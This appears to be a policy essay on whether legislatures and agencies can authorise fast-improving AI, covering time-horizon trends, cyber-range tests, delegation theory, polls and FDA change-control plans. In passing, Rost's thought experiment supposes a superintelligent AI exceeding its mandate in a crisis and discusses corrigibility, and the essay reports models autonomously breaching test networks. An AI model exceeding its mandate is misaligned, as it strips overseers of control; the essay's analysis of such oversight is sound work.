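METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in its original data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, calculates from METR's results that horizons have doubled faster since late 2024, about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months and reports that METR's November update, which added much longer tasks, found that some capabilities were still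 growing exponentially.

### Cyberattacks from April to December 2026

The clearest evidence of rapid change in 2026 comes from AISI's cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. A later version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts and also solved Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, in three of ten (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The improvement came from further work on an existing model, so a rule that required approval only for new models might not have covered it.

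AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant any route for the attacker to find. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A real attack on a well-run company would be harder, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

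AI models took eight months to progress from attacking a weakly defended network to attacking a hardened one. The EU also took eight months to pass the Digital Omnibus, and the US Congress enacted no law on frontier models in that time.

Governments may not have long to respond to each advance. AISI found that the best downloadable models trail the frontier in cyber capabilities by four to seven months. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the current gap holds, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability by about the spring of 2027. A law passed after that could still punish attackers, but it could no longer prevent them from getting the capability.

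### How far AI moves during an approval cycle

If an approval cycle takes *T* months and a capability doubles every *D* months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) before the decision takes effect. At METR's older figure of seven months per doubling, it doubles about 5.6 times before a law that takes 39 months comes into effect. That is a 48-fold increase, enough to go from five-minute tasks to four-hour ones. During a three-month review, the capability grows only about 1.35-fold.

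With the current figure of four months, growth during a three-month review is nearly 1.7-fold, and during a 39-month law about 860-fold.

| Decision | Months | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month model review | 3 | 1.35-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Digital Omnibus, proposal to entry into force | 8 | 2.2-fold | 4-fold |
| SB 53, introduction to effect | 12 | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
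| RAISE Act, introduction to effect | 22 | 9-fold | 45-fold |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 | 48-fold | 860-fold |
| US cyber-incident law, enactment to working rules | At least 48 | At least 116-fold | At least 4,100-fold |
| EU high-risk duties, proposal to effect | 79 | 2,500-fold | 880,000-fold |

The last column applies today's growth rate to cycles of these lengths. It is neither a record of 2021 to 2024, when growth was slower, nor a forecast. An 880,000-fold increase would turn a five-hour task into one that takes a person more than 2,000 working years, and nobody knows whether the trend could continue that far.

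Only the ratio of *T* to *D* matters in the formula. Halving the approval cycle, *T*, as supporters of faster agencies want, therefore has the same effect on growth per cycle as doubling *D*, the time AI capabilities take to double, as supporters of a slowdown want. When *D* fell from seven months to four, growth per cycle increased. To keep it at its earlier level, a legislature that used to take 39 months would now have to finish in about 22.

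### What the doubling time leaves out

METR's tasks are better defined than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

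Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the task lengths estimated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's own figure for real tasks and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would suggest. Naam had to derive the METR-style estimates from a different index of capability, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but the conversion probably does not account for all of such large differences. If performance on messy work doubled only once a year, it would grow less than tenfold during a 39-month legislative process.

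The longest measurements are also weak. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its earlier set of tasks, and the plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed humans on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger called ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for such uncertainty. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, so the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's score.

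A 48-fold rise in task length may be a large or a small advance, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that AI models handle half-hour tasks almost as easily as two-minute ones. Going from three minutes to 30 was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Some of the errors understate AI's speed. AISI limits how much text a model can process in its cyber tasks, and says this understates what recent models can do. Progress may also be accelerating. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on one benchmark index have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but is unsure why.

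The more basic limitation is that a legislature cannot tell from task length when it has to act. The law on whether the contract assistant's signature binds a tenant need not change when the assistant becomes able to work for eight hours instead of four. But the law may have to change if the assistant learns to deceive the other party, even if its time horizon stays the same. The formula measures how outdated the evidence behind a decision may be, not how many new decisions the public has to make.

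### Backlogs and laws that cover many capabilities

If developers submit *a* requests a year and a public body decides *b* of them, the backlog grows by *a* − *b* a year whenever *a* is larger. For example, five developers that each release a major model every two and a half months would submit 24 requests a year. If a legislature voted on each model separately and managed one vote a year, the backlog would grow by 23 a year and reach 69 after three years. At two votes a year, it would still grow by 22 a year.

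A backlog forms easily when AI models are tested one by one. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time-horizon estimate. A public body whose approval the law required could not skip models as METR can.

The result changes if one decision can settle many requests. If each law settles *k* requests, the backlog grows by *a* − *kb*, and there is no backlog if *kb* is at least as large as *a*. A law that takes three years but covers 100 requests settles about 33 a year, more than the 24 that arrive.

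Many laws apply to AI systems that nobody has built yet. For example, a rule that voids leases with unlawful terms covers those leases whichever assistant writes them. A slow legislature becomes a bottleneck only when new capabilities fall outside the categories it has already written, as general-purpose models fell outside those in the AI Act's first draft.

The EU can extend such categories without passing a new law. The Commission can change parts of an existing law through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. As Verfassungsblog recounts, the Commission's first draft of the Act let it change only the uses within high-risk areas such as law enforcement. Parliament wanted to let it add new areas too. The final Act stayed close to the narrower version, though the Commission can also change the computing threshold at which extra duties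 apply to a general-purpose model.

A broad law has its own drawback, since legislators must approve or forbid things they cannot yet picture. If they define the category badly, the mistake affects all 100 requests.

### Whether the delay is a political choice

Legislatures sometimes act quickly, which is the best evidence that they could do so more often. EU institutions spent 39 months on the AI Act but eight on the Omnibus. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in four months while dozens of other AI bills stayed in committee. Mansur Ali Khan and his co-authors point out that party leaders who decide not to take up a bill kill it as effectively as a vote would. Much of the delay therefore results from decisions that nobody has to defend in public.

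Companies have influenced some of these decisions. Verfassungsblog describes industry lobbying to keep the models behind products like ChatGPT out of the AI Act, and in November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on such models. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that 19 of the 35 outside participants informing one state committee on AI came from industry. But industry does not always want delay. One official in *Between Niti and Nyaya* described companies as "begging for guardrails", while another warned that the large model providers have interests of their own. SB 53 passed quickly partly because Anthropic and others found it acceptable.

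Lobbying cannot explain all of the delay. The cyber-incident law had bipartisan support and firm deadlines, but its rules were still late because the details were difficult. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up AI laws. Speed also depends on what a law does. The laws that passed quickly banned one obvious abuse, required disclosure or postponed a duty. None of them created a body that could examine models and block them, and no government has yet shown that it can pass that kind of law in a year.

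More determined politicians could probably get many AI laws from introduction to effect in about a year, as California did with SB 53 after already doing much of the work. At the current doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete would still grow eightfold in that year. Even faster votes on individual models couldn't keep up, so legislatures have to either write laws broad enough to cover future models or delegate decisions about individual models.

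## Which decisions need public approval, and what counts as giving it

If legislatures have to write broad laws or delegate, most new AI capabilities will never get their own public vote. That is a democratic failure only for capabilities that need one, and many do not. An AI contract assistant that gets better at summarising leases saves its owner reading time and affects no one else, but once it starts signing leases, its mistakes affect tenants who never chose it.

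In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) ties the need for public authority to power, meaning the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and beliefs. He argues that power should meet stricter standards the more it affects people's interests, the more parts of their lives it reaches and the fewer people control it. The standards should also be stricter for someone who makes and enforces rules for others, which he calls governing, than for a company that only tries to sell something.

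If Lazar is right, the number of new capabilities is a poor guide to how many public decisions are needed. Some capabilities give nobody power over anyone else, and the need for a decision can arise without any new capability. If one landlord in a city uses the contract assistant, a tenant who dislikes its terms can look elsewhere. If nearly all of them use it, the company that drafted those terms in effect writes the city's rental rules, even though the model hasn't changed.

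### Authorising an act, authorising a body and checking the body

A legislature that wants control over leases signed by AI assistants can authorise the signing directly, by allowing assistants to sign leases below a certain rent. Or it can authorise a body to decide, such as a housing agency that licenses any assistant meeting a legal standard. It can then hold that body to account by questioning its head in public, overruling it or abolishing it.

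If a legislature delegates licensing to an agency, it does not have to vote on every licence, and hearings on the agency's record need not delay licensing. Much of the bottleneck in democratic approval therefore comes from asking legislatures to decide questions that an authorised body could decide.

Good supervision does not make up for missing authorisation. Lazar's example is the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's decisions about what people may post. He thinks its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedure impeccable, but he concludes that it has no authority to govern, since it exists only because the company decided to create it.

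Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that whoever exercises governing power must be able to show an audit trail of who authorised them, and who authorised that body, all the way back to the public. Authorisation can be missing even where a government has delegated something. Governments typically don't hold online platforms liable for pirated material if the platforms block it promptly. The platforms built software that blocks too much, because this keeps their costs and legal risks low. In Lazar's view they are rewriting copyright law, which nobody authorised them to do. The same problem would arise if an AI agency let developers define what counts as a dangerous model.

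### What entitles companies to build such systems

Lazar asks what those with power use it for, how they use it, and what gives them the right to it. When AI companies "align" a model with human values, they address only the first question. Picking good values doesn't give a company the right to pick them alone for a model that millions of people rely on, just as ruling wisely doesn't give a dictator the right to rule.

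Lazar sets five procedural requirements. People subject to the power should have a part in making its rules and be able to see how its holders apply them. The holders should apply the rules consistently and answer for abuses. People must also have a reasonable chance to resist when everything else fails. Software makes this last requirement hard to meet. A tenant can defy an unjust law and invite others to join in, but cannot choose an option that the designers left out of the program.

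Lazar holds that power has proper authority only if the community subject to it has authorised it through democratic procedures. He therefore asks on what basis AI labs think they have democratic authority to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) answer that the labs have no such authority. They want a "democratic greenlight", in which the public decides whether it wants AGI at all and what guardrails to put around it. Even if the public said yes, they would want a publicly funded developer alongside the private ones, because tens of billions of dollars in investment will otherwise determine the agenda. Lazar goes further in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), arguing that societies should prevent the deployment of all-powerful AI systems even if engineers can align them, because such a system could hardly ever govern with proper authority.

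The companies can reasonably reply that inventors do not normally need a parliament's permission, and that a legislature that could ban their research but has not done so has arguably allowed it. This would be more convincing if legislatures had considered the matter. Congress hardly ever reaches a decision on an AI bill, so its inaction is weak evidence of what it would permit. The companies could also say that building a model is not governing anyone. That is true of a model that stays inside the lab, but the intrusions of 2026 showed that models can harm outsiders during testing. On the other side, Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as a precedent for public refusal, but it is a weak precedent because no large industry depended on cloning.

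Even if Lazar and Pascal are right, their demand would add little to the backlog of decisions. Whether to build AGI is an enormous question, but the public would not have to answer it again for every model. Nor would the public support that the Statement on Superintelligence requires have to be renewed each time.

### When delegation keeps its legitimacy

Central banks are the best-developed example of legitimate delegation. Elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain, so many countries let unelected experts run monetary policy. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Tony Rost takes his conditions for such delegation from the former central banker Paul Tucker. The legislature must set a clear mandate with explicit limits and require the bank to be open about its work.

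The central bank publishes its minutes, its head testifies before legislators, and politicians can change its mandate or appoint someone else. Rost stresses that each of these checks works without the others. A central banker whose reasoning is hard to follow must still testify and can be replaced when the term ends.

Regulatory agencies can meet similar conditions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements that either govern AI or have been proposed as models for governing it. It gives its highest rating for accountability to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for its work on medical devices that use AI. The FDA publishes summaries of its decisions, holds public advisory meetings and can recall a device.

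AISI, the UK's testing institute, has a weaker foundation because ministers created it without legislation. They changed its mandate twice in 15 months, moving from broad AI safety to national security and dropping bias and discrimination. Ministers answer to Parliament, so some accountability remains. But Parliament never set limits on the institute, so nobody can show that ministers exceeded them.

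A legislature that delegates a power must also be able to take it back in practice. In the European Union, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposed law deals with something better left to member states. If the objections reach a third of the available votes, the Commission must reconsider the proposal, but it may still go ahead. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on collective action by workers. The Commission did not accept their objection, and said it was withdrawing the proposal because member states' governments did not support it. A legislature that could only ask an AI agency to reconsider its decisions would have similarly little control.

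An AI agency would also be harder to supervise than a central bank. Legislators who know little economics can still see whether inflation is close to its target, but they would have no comparable number for judging whether AI models are safe.

### When overseers cannot judge what they oversee

Rost sets six requirements for any arrangement that gives an AI system a role in government:

- **Legitimacy:** people can understand and assess the reasons for decisions.
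- **Accountability:** those in charge disclose what they do, justify it and face consequences.
- **Corrigibility:** people can correct the system or shut it down.
- **Non-domination:** nobody can interfere in other people's lives at will, without effective means for them to contest it.
- **Subsidiarity:** decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them.
- **Resilience:** one failure does not bring down the rest.

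Rost tested an imaginary case in which a superintelligent AI holds a limited public office, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Humans can override it and must reauthorise it periodically. Even assuming that the AI at least tries to do its job, he found that the arrangement would fail on legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience under any implementation. He thinks technical progress might solve the problems with accountability and corrigibility.

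Only some of these failures result from people being unable to judge the AI. Legitimacy fails because citizens cannot assess reasoning beyond human understanding, and non-domination fails because they cannot effectively contest the decisions of a system so much more capable than they are. Rost thinks both would need new political theory. Accountability weakens for the same reason, so checks that normally back one another up would fail together. Subsidiarity fails because a system that outperforms everyone keeps acquiring tasks, whether legislators hand them over or it exceeds its mandate in a crisis. Resilience fails because everyone depends on a single system. Better institutions might fix these last two.

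The result follows partly from the test's design, because Rost takes his requirements from democratic theory, which assumes that people can understand those who govern them, and applies these requirements to something people cannot understand. He acknowledges this objection and replies that the same requirements give mixed results for existing institutions, which would not happen if the test were rigged.

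His imaginary AI also governs people, whereas the agencies in the American proposals would be human bodies that oversee AI, so the finding does not show that delegating to such an agency must fail. It does suggest that delegation would fail if the agency's staff could no longer tell what a model can do, because legislators who questioned them would learn very little, however good the hearings were.

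In Rost's comparison of six arrangements, the voluntary safety commitments of the leading AI labs do worst, failing on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience. He made all the ratings himself, and he cannot tell whether the weaker results are due to more capable AI or to weaker institutions. Voluntary rules would probably do badly on these requirements whatever product the companies made.

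### How much power a public process has

A company or agency that consults the public may still ignore the answer. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how much decision-making power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. They illustrate it with rules on how AI may try to persuade people:

- **Level 0:** the organisation writes the rules alone.
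- **Level 1:** a democratic process produces recommendations, which the organisation interprets as it likes.
- **Level 2:** the process produces finished rules, and the organisation adopts them unless it amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance.
- **Level 3:** the rules are binding if they are feasible, and the organisation has no veto.
- **Level 4:** a binding process starts automatically when a specified condition occurs.
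- **Level 5:** democratic institutions also decide when and how to use such processes.

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. In 2023, for example, Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans suggest and rate principles for a research model, and later used one of those principles to train a model it released. This fits level 1, because the company decided what to do with the results.

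Ovadya and colleagues also assess whether the process is representative and well informed, whether the organisation can bind itself, and whether the public trusts the result. A higher level is not always better, because a binding process that does badly on these criteria can lock in a poor decision.

Lazar and Pascal object that democratic inputs are not democratic control, because whoever invites the inputs also sets the agenda. This is a strong objection to the lower levels, where the organisation chooses the question and when to ask it. At level 4, the organisation no longer controls the timing. But even at level 5, a company's process would still get its power from the company, which is also the problem with Facebook's Oversight Board. A public agency running the same process under a statute would not have this problem. The scale measures how much power an organisation has given away,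 but not whether it was entitled to that power.

### A mandate for chatbots, applied to agents

Suppose a legislature creates an agency in 2023 to license "conversational AI". By law, the agency must approve any system that identifies itself as a machine, protects users' data and answers at least 99% of questions correctly. The agency licenses the contract assistant, which at that point only explains leases. In 2026 the developer updates it so that it can negotiate a lease, sign it and pay the deposit on its own. It still converses, identifies itself as a machine and answers as accurately as before.

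Read literally, the licence covers the update. The developer would add that the legislature chose a broad category to avoid voting on every new version. A tenants' group would reply that legislators considered the risk of bad advice, which a person can check or ignore, but not the risk of a bad signature.

The tenants' group has the better argument, because the accuracy rule protected people only as long as somebody read the answer before acting on it. An assistant that makes a serious error in one of every 100 leases will make 100 such errors in 10,000 leases. If it is a chatbot, users will catch some of the bad advice before they sign, but if it is an agent, it will sign all 100 bad contracts itself.

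Neither the developer nor the agency has much reason to point out that a mandate has run out, since reading it broadly saves the developer a new application and gives the agency more to regulate. The legislature would do better to specify in advance when the mandate ends. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a decision could bind for two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices agree in advance on which changes they may make without a new review. Lazar's account of power and Rost's account of oversight suggest two further tests.

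| What triggers a fresh decision | Effect on the contract assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Reopens the licence every two years | The assistant may start signing leases long before the date |
| A model passes a benchmark | Reopens it when the assistant can, say, complete day-long tasks | A higher score need not mean more power over anyone |
| The developer makes a change that is not on an approved list | Reopens it as soon as the assistant can sign | Trivial changes may also be missing from the list |
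| The system gains a new kind of power over others | Reopens it as soon as the assistant can bind tenants | People will disagree about what counts as new |
| The agency can no longer check compliance | Reopens it if the agency cannot tell good leases from bad ones | The agency has to admit that it is out of its depth |

Dates and benchmarks are easy to apply as triggers for a vote, but they fit the problem badly. At the current doubling time of four months, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow 64-fold in two years. Voting at every doubling would mean three votes a year, which would bring back the bottleneck. Voting after every tenfold increase would mean a vote about every 13 months, but the growth in task length would be the only reason for holding it.

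New power over others is the best reason for a fresh vote, since it is what required authorisation in the first place. Recognising it takes judgment, so the legislature could use the simpler tests (a date, a benchmark or an unlisted change) to start a review automatically, as at level 4. The reviewer would decide whether the assistant now has a power over other people that the legislature never considered. If so, the old licence would still cover conversation, but signing would wait for a vote. Rost recommends independent judges for disputes about the limits of a mandate, and this review needs them too. Most updates would pass without a vote, so the legislature would deal only with the few that matter.

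### What polls, elections and local votes can authorise

Anyone who wants AI policy to follow public opinion can point to recent polls. Hendrix gives the wording of five national ones from 2026, conducted by The Economist with YouGov, AP-NORC, Quinnipiac University, CBS News with YouGov, and Fox News.

| Pollster | Dates and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% too quickly |
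| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast", not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Whether US companies should stop or slow work on powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
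| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence" is moving too quickly, too slowly or about right | 59% too quickly |

Quinnipiac and CBS both asked what companies should do, within two weeks of each other, yet their totals for stopping or slowing down differ by 22 points. The margins of error, 3.5 and 2.5 points, are far too small to explain this, but the wording probably explains much of it. Quinnipiac offered a slowdown that would last until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety, which sounds more reasonable than a slowdown with no stated purpose. Fox asked about the use of AI, so a respondent could have been thinking of chatbots in schools and had no view on research.

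Support for slowing down also crosses party lines, though unevenly. Between 54% and 59% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast in the three polls that covered its pace and reported answers by party, but only 41% in the CBS poll wanted companies to slow down or stop.

These polls are good evidence that many Americans do not accept the current pace, and they give legislators a reason to take up the issue. But they cannot authorise a particular slowdown. Only Quinnipiac's question indicated how long a slowdown should last, and none of the questions mentioned who should enforce it or what people would give up for it. People who answer a pollster also have no responsibility for what follows.

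Elections give authority to the people who win them rather than to particular policies. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) interprets the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms as a demand for AI rules. She cites exit polls in which voters said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice for Congress. Trahan is a Democratic House member with her own AI bill, so she has an interest in this interpretation. The news outlet Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

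The new Congress has the same authority whoever is right. It may pass an AI law or leave AI alone, even if people voted entirely on the cost of living. Voters in the midterms authorised Congress to decide, but they did not approve or reject any capability. A voter who wanted both stricter AI rules and lower taxes may have had to choose between them.

The local votes on data centres came closest to authorising an act, because voters made a definite choice about something they would have to live with. According to Trahan, voters in ten states decided more than 40 such measures in November and chose limits in all but one case. But the places that hold these votes are probably those where opposition is strongest, so the results are a poor guide to national opinion. Residents may also be voting about electricity bills, water or noise. And a town can decide only what happens on its own land. The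 company can train the same model elsewhere if the town refuses, and residents who accept a data centre have not agreed on anyone else's behalf to what the model will do.

### Whether widespread use counts as consent

AI companies can argue that the public has approved AI by adopting it. Enormous numbers of people use their products, and anyone who dislikes a product can stop using it or switch to a competitor.

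Lazar gives several reasons to doubt this. People can consent only for themselves, and much of what they agree to affects others. A landlord who accepts the contract assistant's terms cannot consent for the tenant who must deal with it. Consent also requires a reasonable alternative. A tenant who could choose only between two landlords with equally bad assistants would not have authorised either. But it would be puzzling if a good alternative were enough, because a badly run service could then claim authority over its users merely because they could have gone to a well-run competitor. Finally, being free to take a service or leave it gives users no say in its rules.

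*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) adds that companies often confuse access with control. "Democratising AI" can mean letting more people use it, letting more people help to develop it, sharing the profits or giving the public power over decisions about it. These aims can conflict. The paper gives the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs that could also discover toxins for chemical weapons. A public with control over the tool might restrict it to licensed researchers and share the medicines widely, so fewer people would use the tool even though the public had more say over it.

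Using a product can still count as limited approval of it. Lazar accepts that people endorse a power to some degree when they could resist it without much personal sacrifice and choose not to. Somebody who asks a chatbot for recipes, and could easily stop, has accepted that service for that purpose. They have not accepted an update that lets the chatbot spend money, still less whatever model the company builds next. Heavy users can therefore tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without contradicting themselves, because they can like the current product and still want a say in what comes after it.

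## How existing approval systems cope with fast-changing products

Legislatures delegated the approval of drugs, medical devices and vehicles to agencies long before AI. Some of these agencies now decide much faster, and the FDA approves certain changes to medical software in advance. These methods work best when the regulator knows what a product is for.

### Years of drug trials, months of review

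Amodei warns that AI will "jam or overload" the system for approving drugs. A typical drug candidate spends seven to eight years in that system, but only a small part of that time waiting for officials.

Before an American company tests a new drug on people, it sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results. Trials can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. They usually start with a few dozen people and end with hundreds or thousands. The company then applies for permission to sell the drug. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to decide within about 12 months, or eight if the drug could be a significant improvement on existing treatments. Even if the FDA decided on the day an application arrived, the drug would still take at least six of Amodei's seven to eight years.

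If the FDA does nothing for 30 days, a trial can go ahead, but if it misses its target date for a sales application, the company has to keep waiting. The difference makes sense because a trial exposes a limited number of volunteers under medical supervision, while a sale may expose millions of people without close monitoring. A legislature could treat AI the same way, letting small, supervised trials begin if the regulator misses its deadline but making general release wait for approval.

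In the early 1990s the FDA typically took more than two years to review a new drug. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to hire reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. By 1998 the median time for ordinary new drugs had fallen to just over a year. A company now pays over $4 million to submit an application with clinical data, so the fees from three applications exceed the annual budget that Kornbluh reports for CAISI.

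The faster reviews had drawbacks. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter et al., 2012) found that FDA approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems once on sale, including withdrawals and severe warnings. Haste may not fully explain this, since difficult cases are also more likely to run up to a deadline. The fees also make the FDA depend on the industry, which negotiates review targets with the agency every five years. An AI agency could copy the fees and extra staff but treat its deadlines more flexibly.

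### Whether AI would overload the drug regulators

More drug candidates would first strain the hospitals, doctors and patients needed for trials, none of which the FDA supplies. Most candidates fail in trials, so FDA reviewers see only the ones that succeed.

Suppose 500 candidates enter trials each year and a tenth succeed, so reviewers receive 50 applications. If AI doubled the number of candidates, they would receive 100. If it also doubled the success rate, as Amodei's hopes for better drugs imply, they would receive 200. The backlog at an agency that could handle only 50 would then grow by 150 applications a year. Amodei could therefore be right about the overload. Hiring more reviewers, which the companies' fees could pay for, would relieve it but would not shorten the six years of trials.

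Amodei hopes that more effective drugs will need smaller clinical trials. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many. But however well the drug works, a trial still needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000. And a one-year trial can't reveal harm that takes three years to appear.

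Amodei also wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions in place of some experiments, such as toxicity tests in several animal species. He suggests "synthetic control arms", which use data or simulation in place of some of the patients in a comparison group. He also suggests more use of surrogate endpoints, which are early signs that stand in for the outcome patients care about. Setting these standards early would avoid a delay later. But regulators would still need results from real patients to check whether the predictions were accurate, and a drug can improve a surrogate endpoint without making anyone live longer.

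AI medical devices offer a partial test of the claim that growth will overload approval systems, because their number has already grown quickly. The FDA's list of such devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA authorised 794 AI devices from 2023 to 2025. That is about half of the total since 1995, so the agency has kept making decisions despite the growth.

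But 96% of the entries came through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA can decide many such cases because it does not have to assess each device from scratch. Amodei expects AI to create entirely new forms of therapy, which would have no earlier product to be compared with.

### Approving updates before they exist

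Software makers can keep improving a medical program after its release, but the FDA's rules are better suited to pills, which manufacturers can't keep improving in this way. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker that significantly changes a device normally has to apply again.

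In 2019 the FDA proposed approving some changes in advance, through what it calls a predetermined change control plan. Congress expressly authorised such plans in 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, sets out how they work:

1. The maker lists the changes it intends to make. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
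2. For each change, the maker fixes in advance how it will gather data, retrain the program and test the result, and what score counts as a pass. It also explains how it will tell users.
3. The maker assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. It can ask for revisions, or approve the device without the plan.
5. When an update is ready, the maker checks that it is on the list and runs the agreed tests. If the update passes, the maker records the results and releases it without asking the FDA.
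6. If the update fails a test or is not on the list, the ordinary rules apply, and the maker will probably need a new approval. If it sells the update anyway, the FDA can seize the product or go to court.

The FDA thus decides once how well the program must perform, and the maker checks each version against that standard. In the backlog formula, where one decision settles *k* requests, a plan raises *k*. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts changes that a provider defined at the outset from a new assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

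### A lung-scan program and its second version

Fibresolve, a program from the Californian company Imvaria, analyzes chest scans of patients with scarred lungs. It reports whether a scan suggests idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a serious disease that doctors may otherwise need a surgical biopsy to confirm.

The FDA received the application for Fibresolve in June 2022 and approved it in January 2024, more than 18 months later, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN220040*. The agency described serious doubts in its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*. On scans of the recommended quality, the program caught 55% of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis cases, while a panel of experts working without biopsies caught 20%. But it wrongly flagged 18% of the other patients, compared with 5% for the experts. The scans dated from 2005 to 2018, and the FDA disagreed with the company's choice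 of success measures. The agency concluded that the program offered "a small probable benefit" and required a further study on modern scans after release.

Imvaria applied for a change plan in June 2025, and FDA records show that the agency cleared it 130 days later. In its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) allowed Imvaria to change the model architecture, use new training data, and add inputs alongside the scan. A major change in what doctors use the program for would still need a new submission.

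Version 2 uses the plan. It adds a second model that takes in the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan, and the program falls back on version 1 if those details are missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions on the same 300 patients. The research team includes Imvaria's chief executive. Version 2 caught 37 of the 83 IPF cases, three more than version 1, and wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217 patients, three fewer than version 1. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

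The study appeared less than nine months after the FDA cleared the plan, less than half the time the original review took. The plan therefore probably saves time, but its tests are not very demanding. Version 2 only had to show that it was not ten or more percentage points worse than version 1. For a program that catches 41% of cases, a ten-point drop would mean missing about a quarter of the cases it now catches. If each new version only has to come close to the one before it, small losses can add up over several updates. The plan limits this by also requiring every version to meet the original minimum standards.

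Testing on the same patients is another weakness. The FDA had already worried about these patients' old scans, so good results on them are weak evidence of how the product performs on modern scans. And a maker that tries enough versions on one set of patients will eventually find one that passes partly by luck. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not an independent validation.

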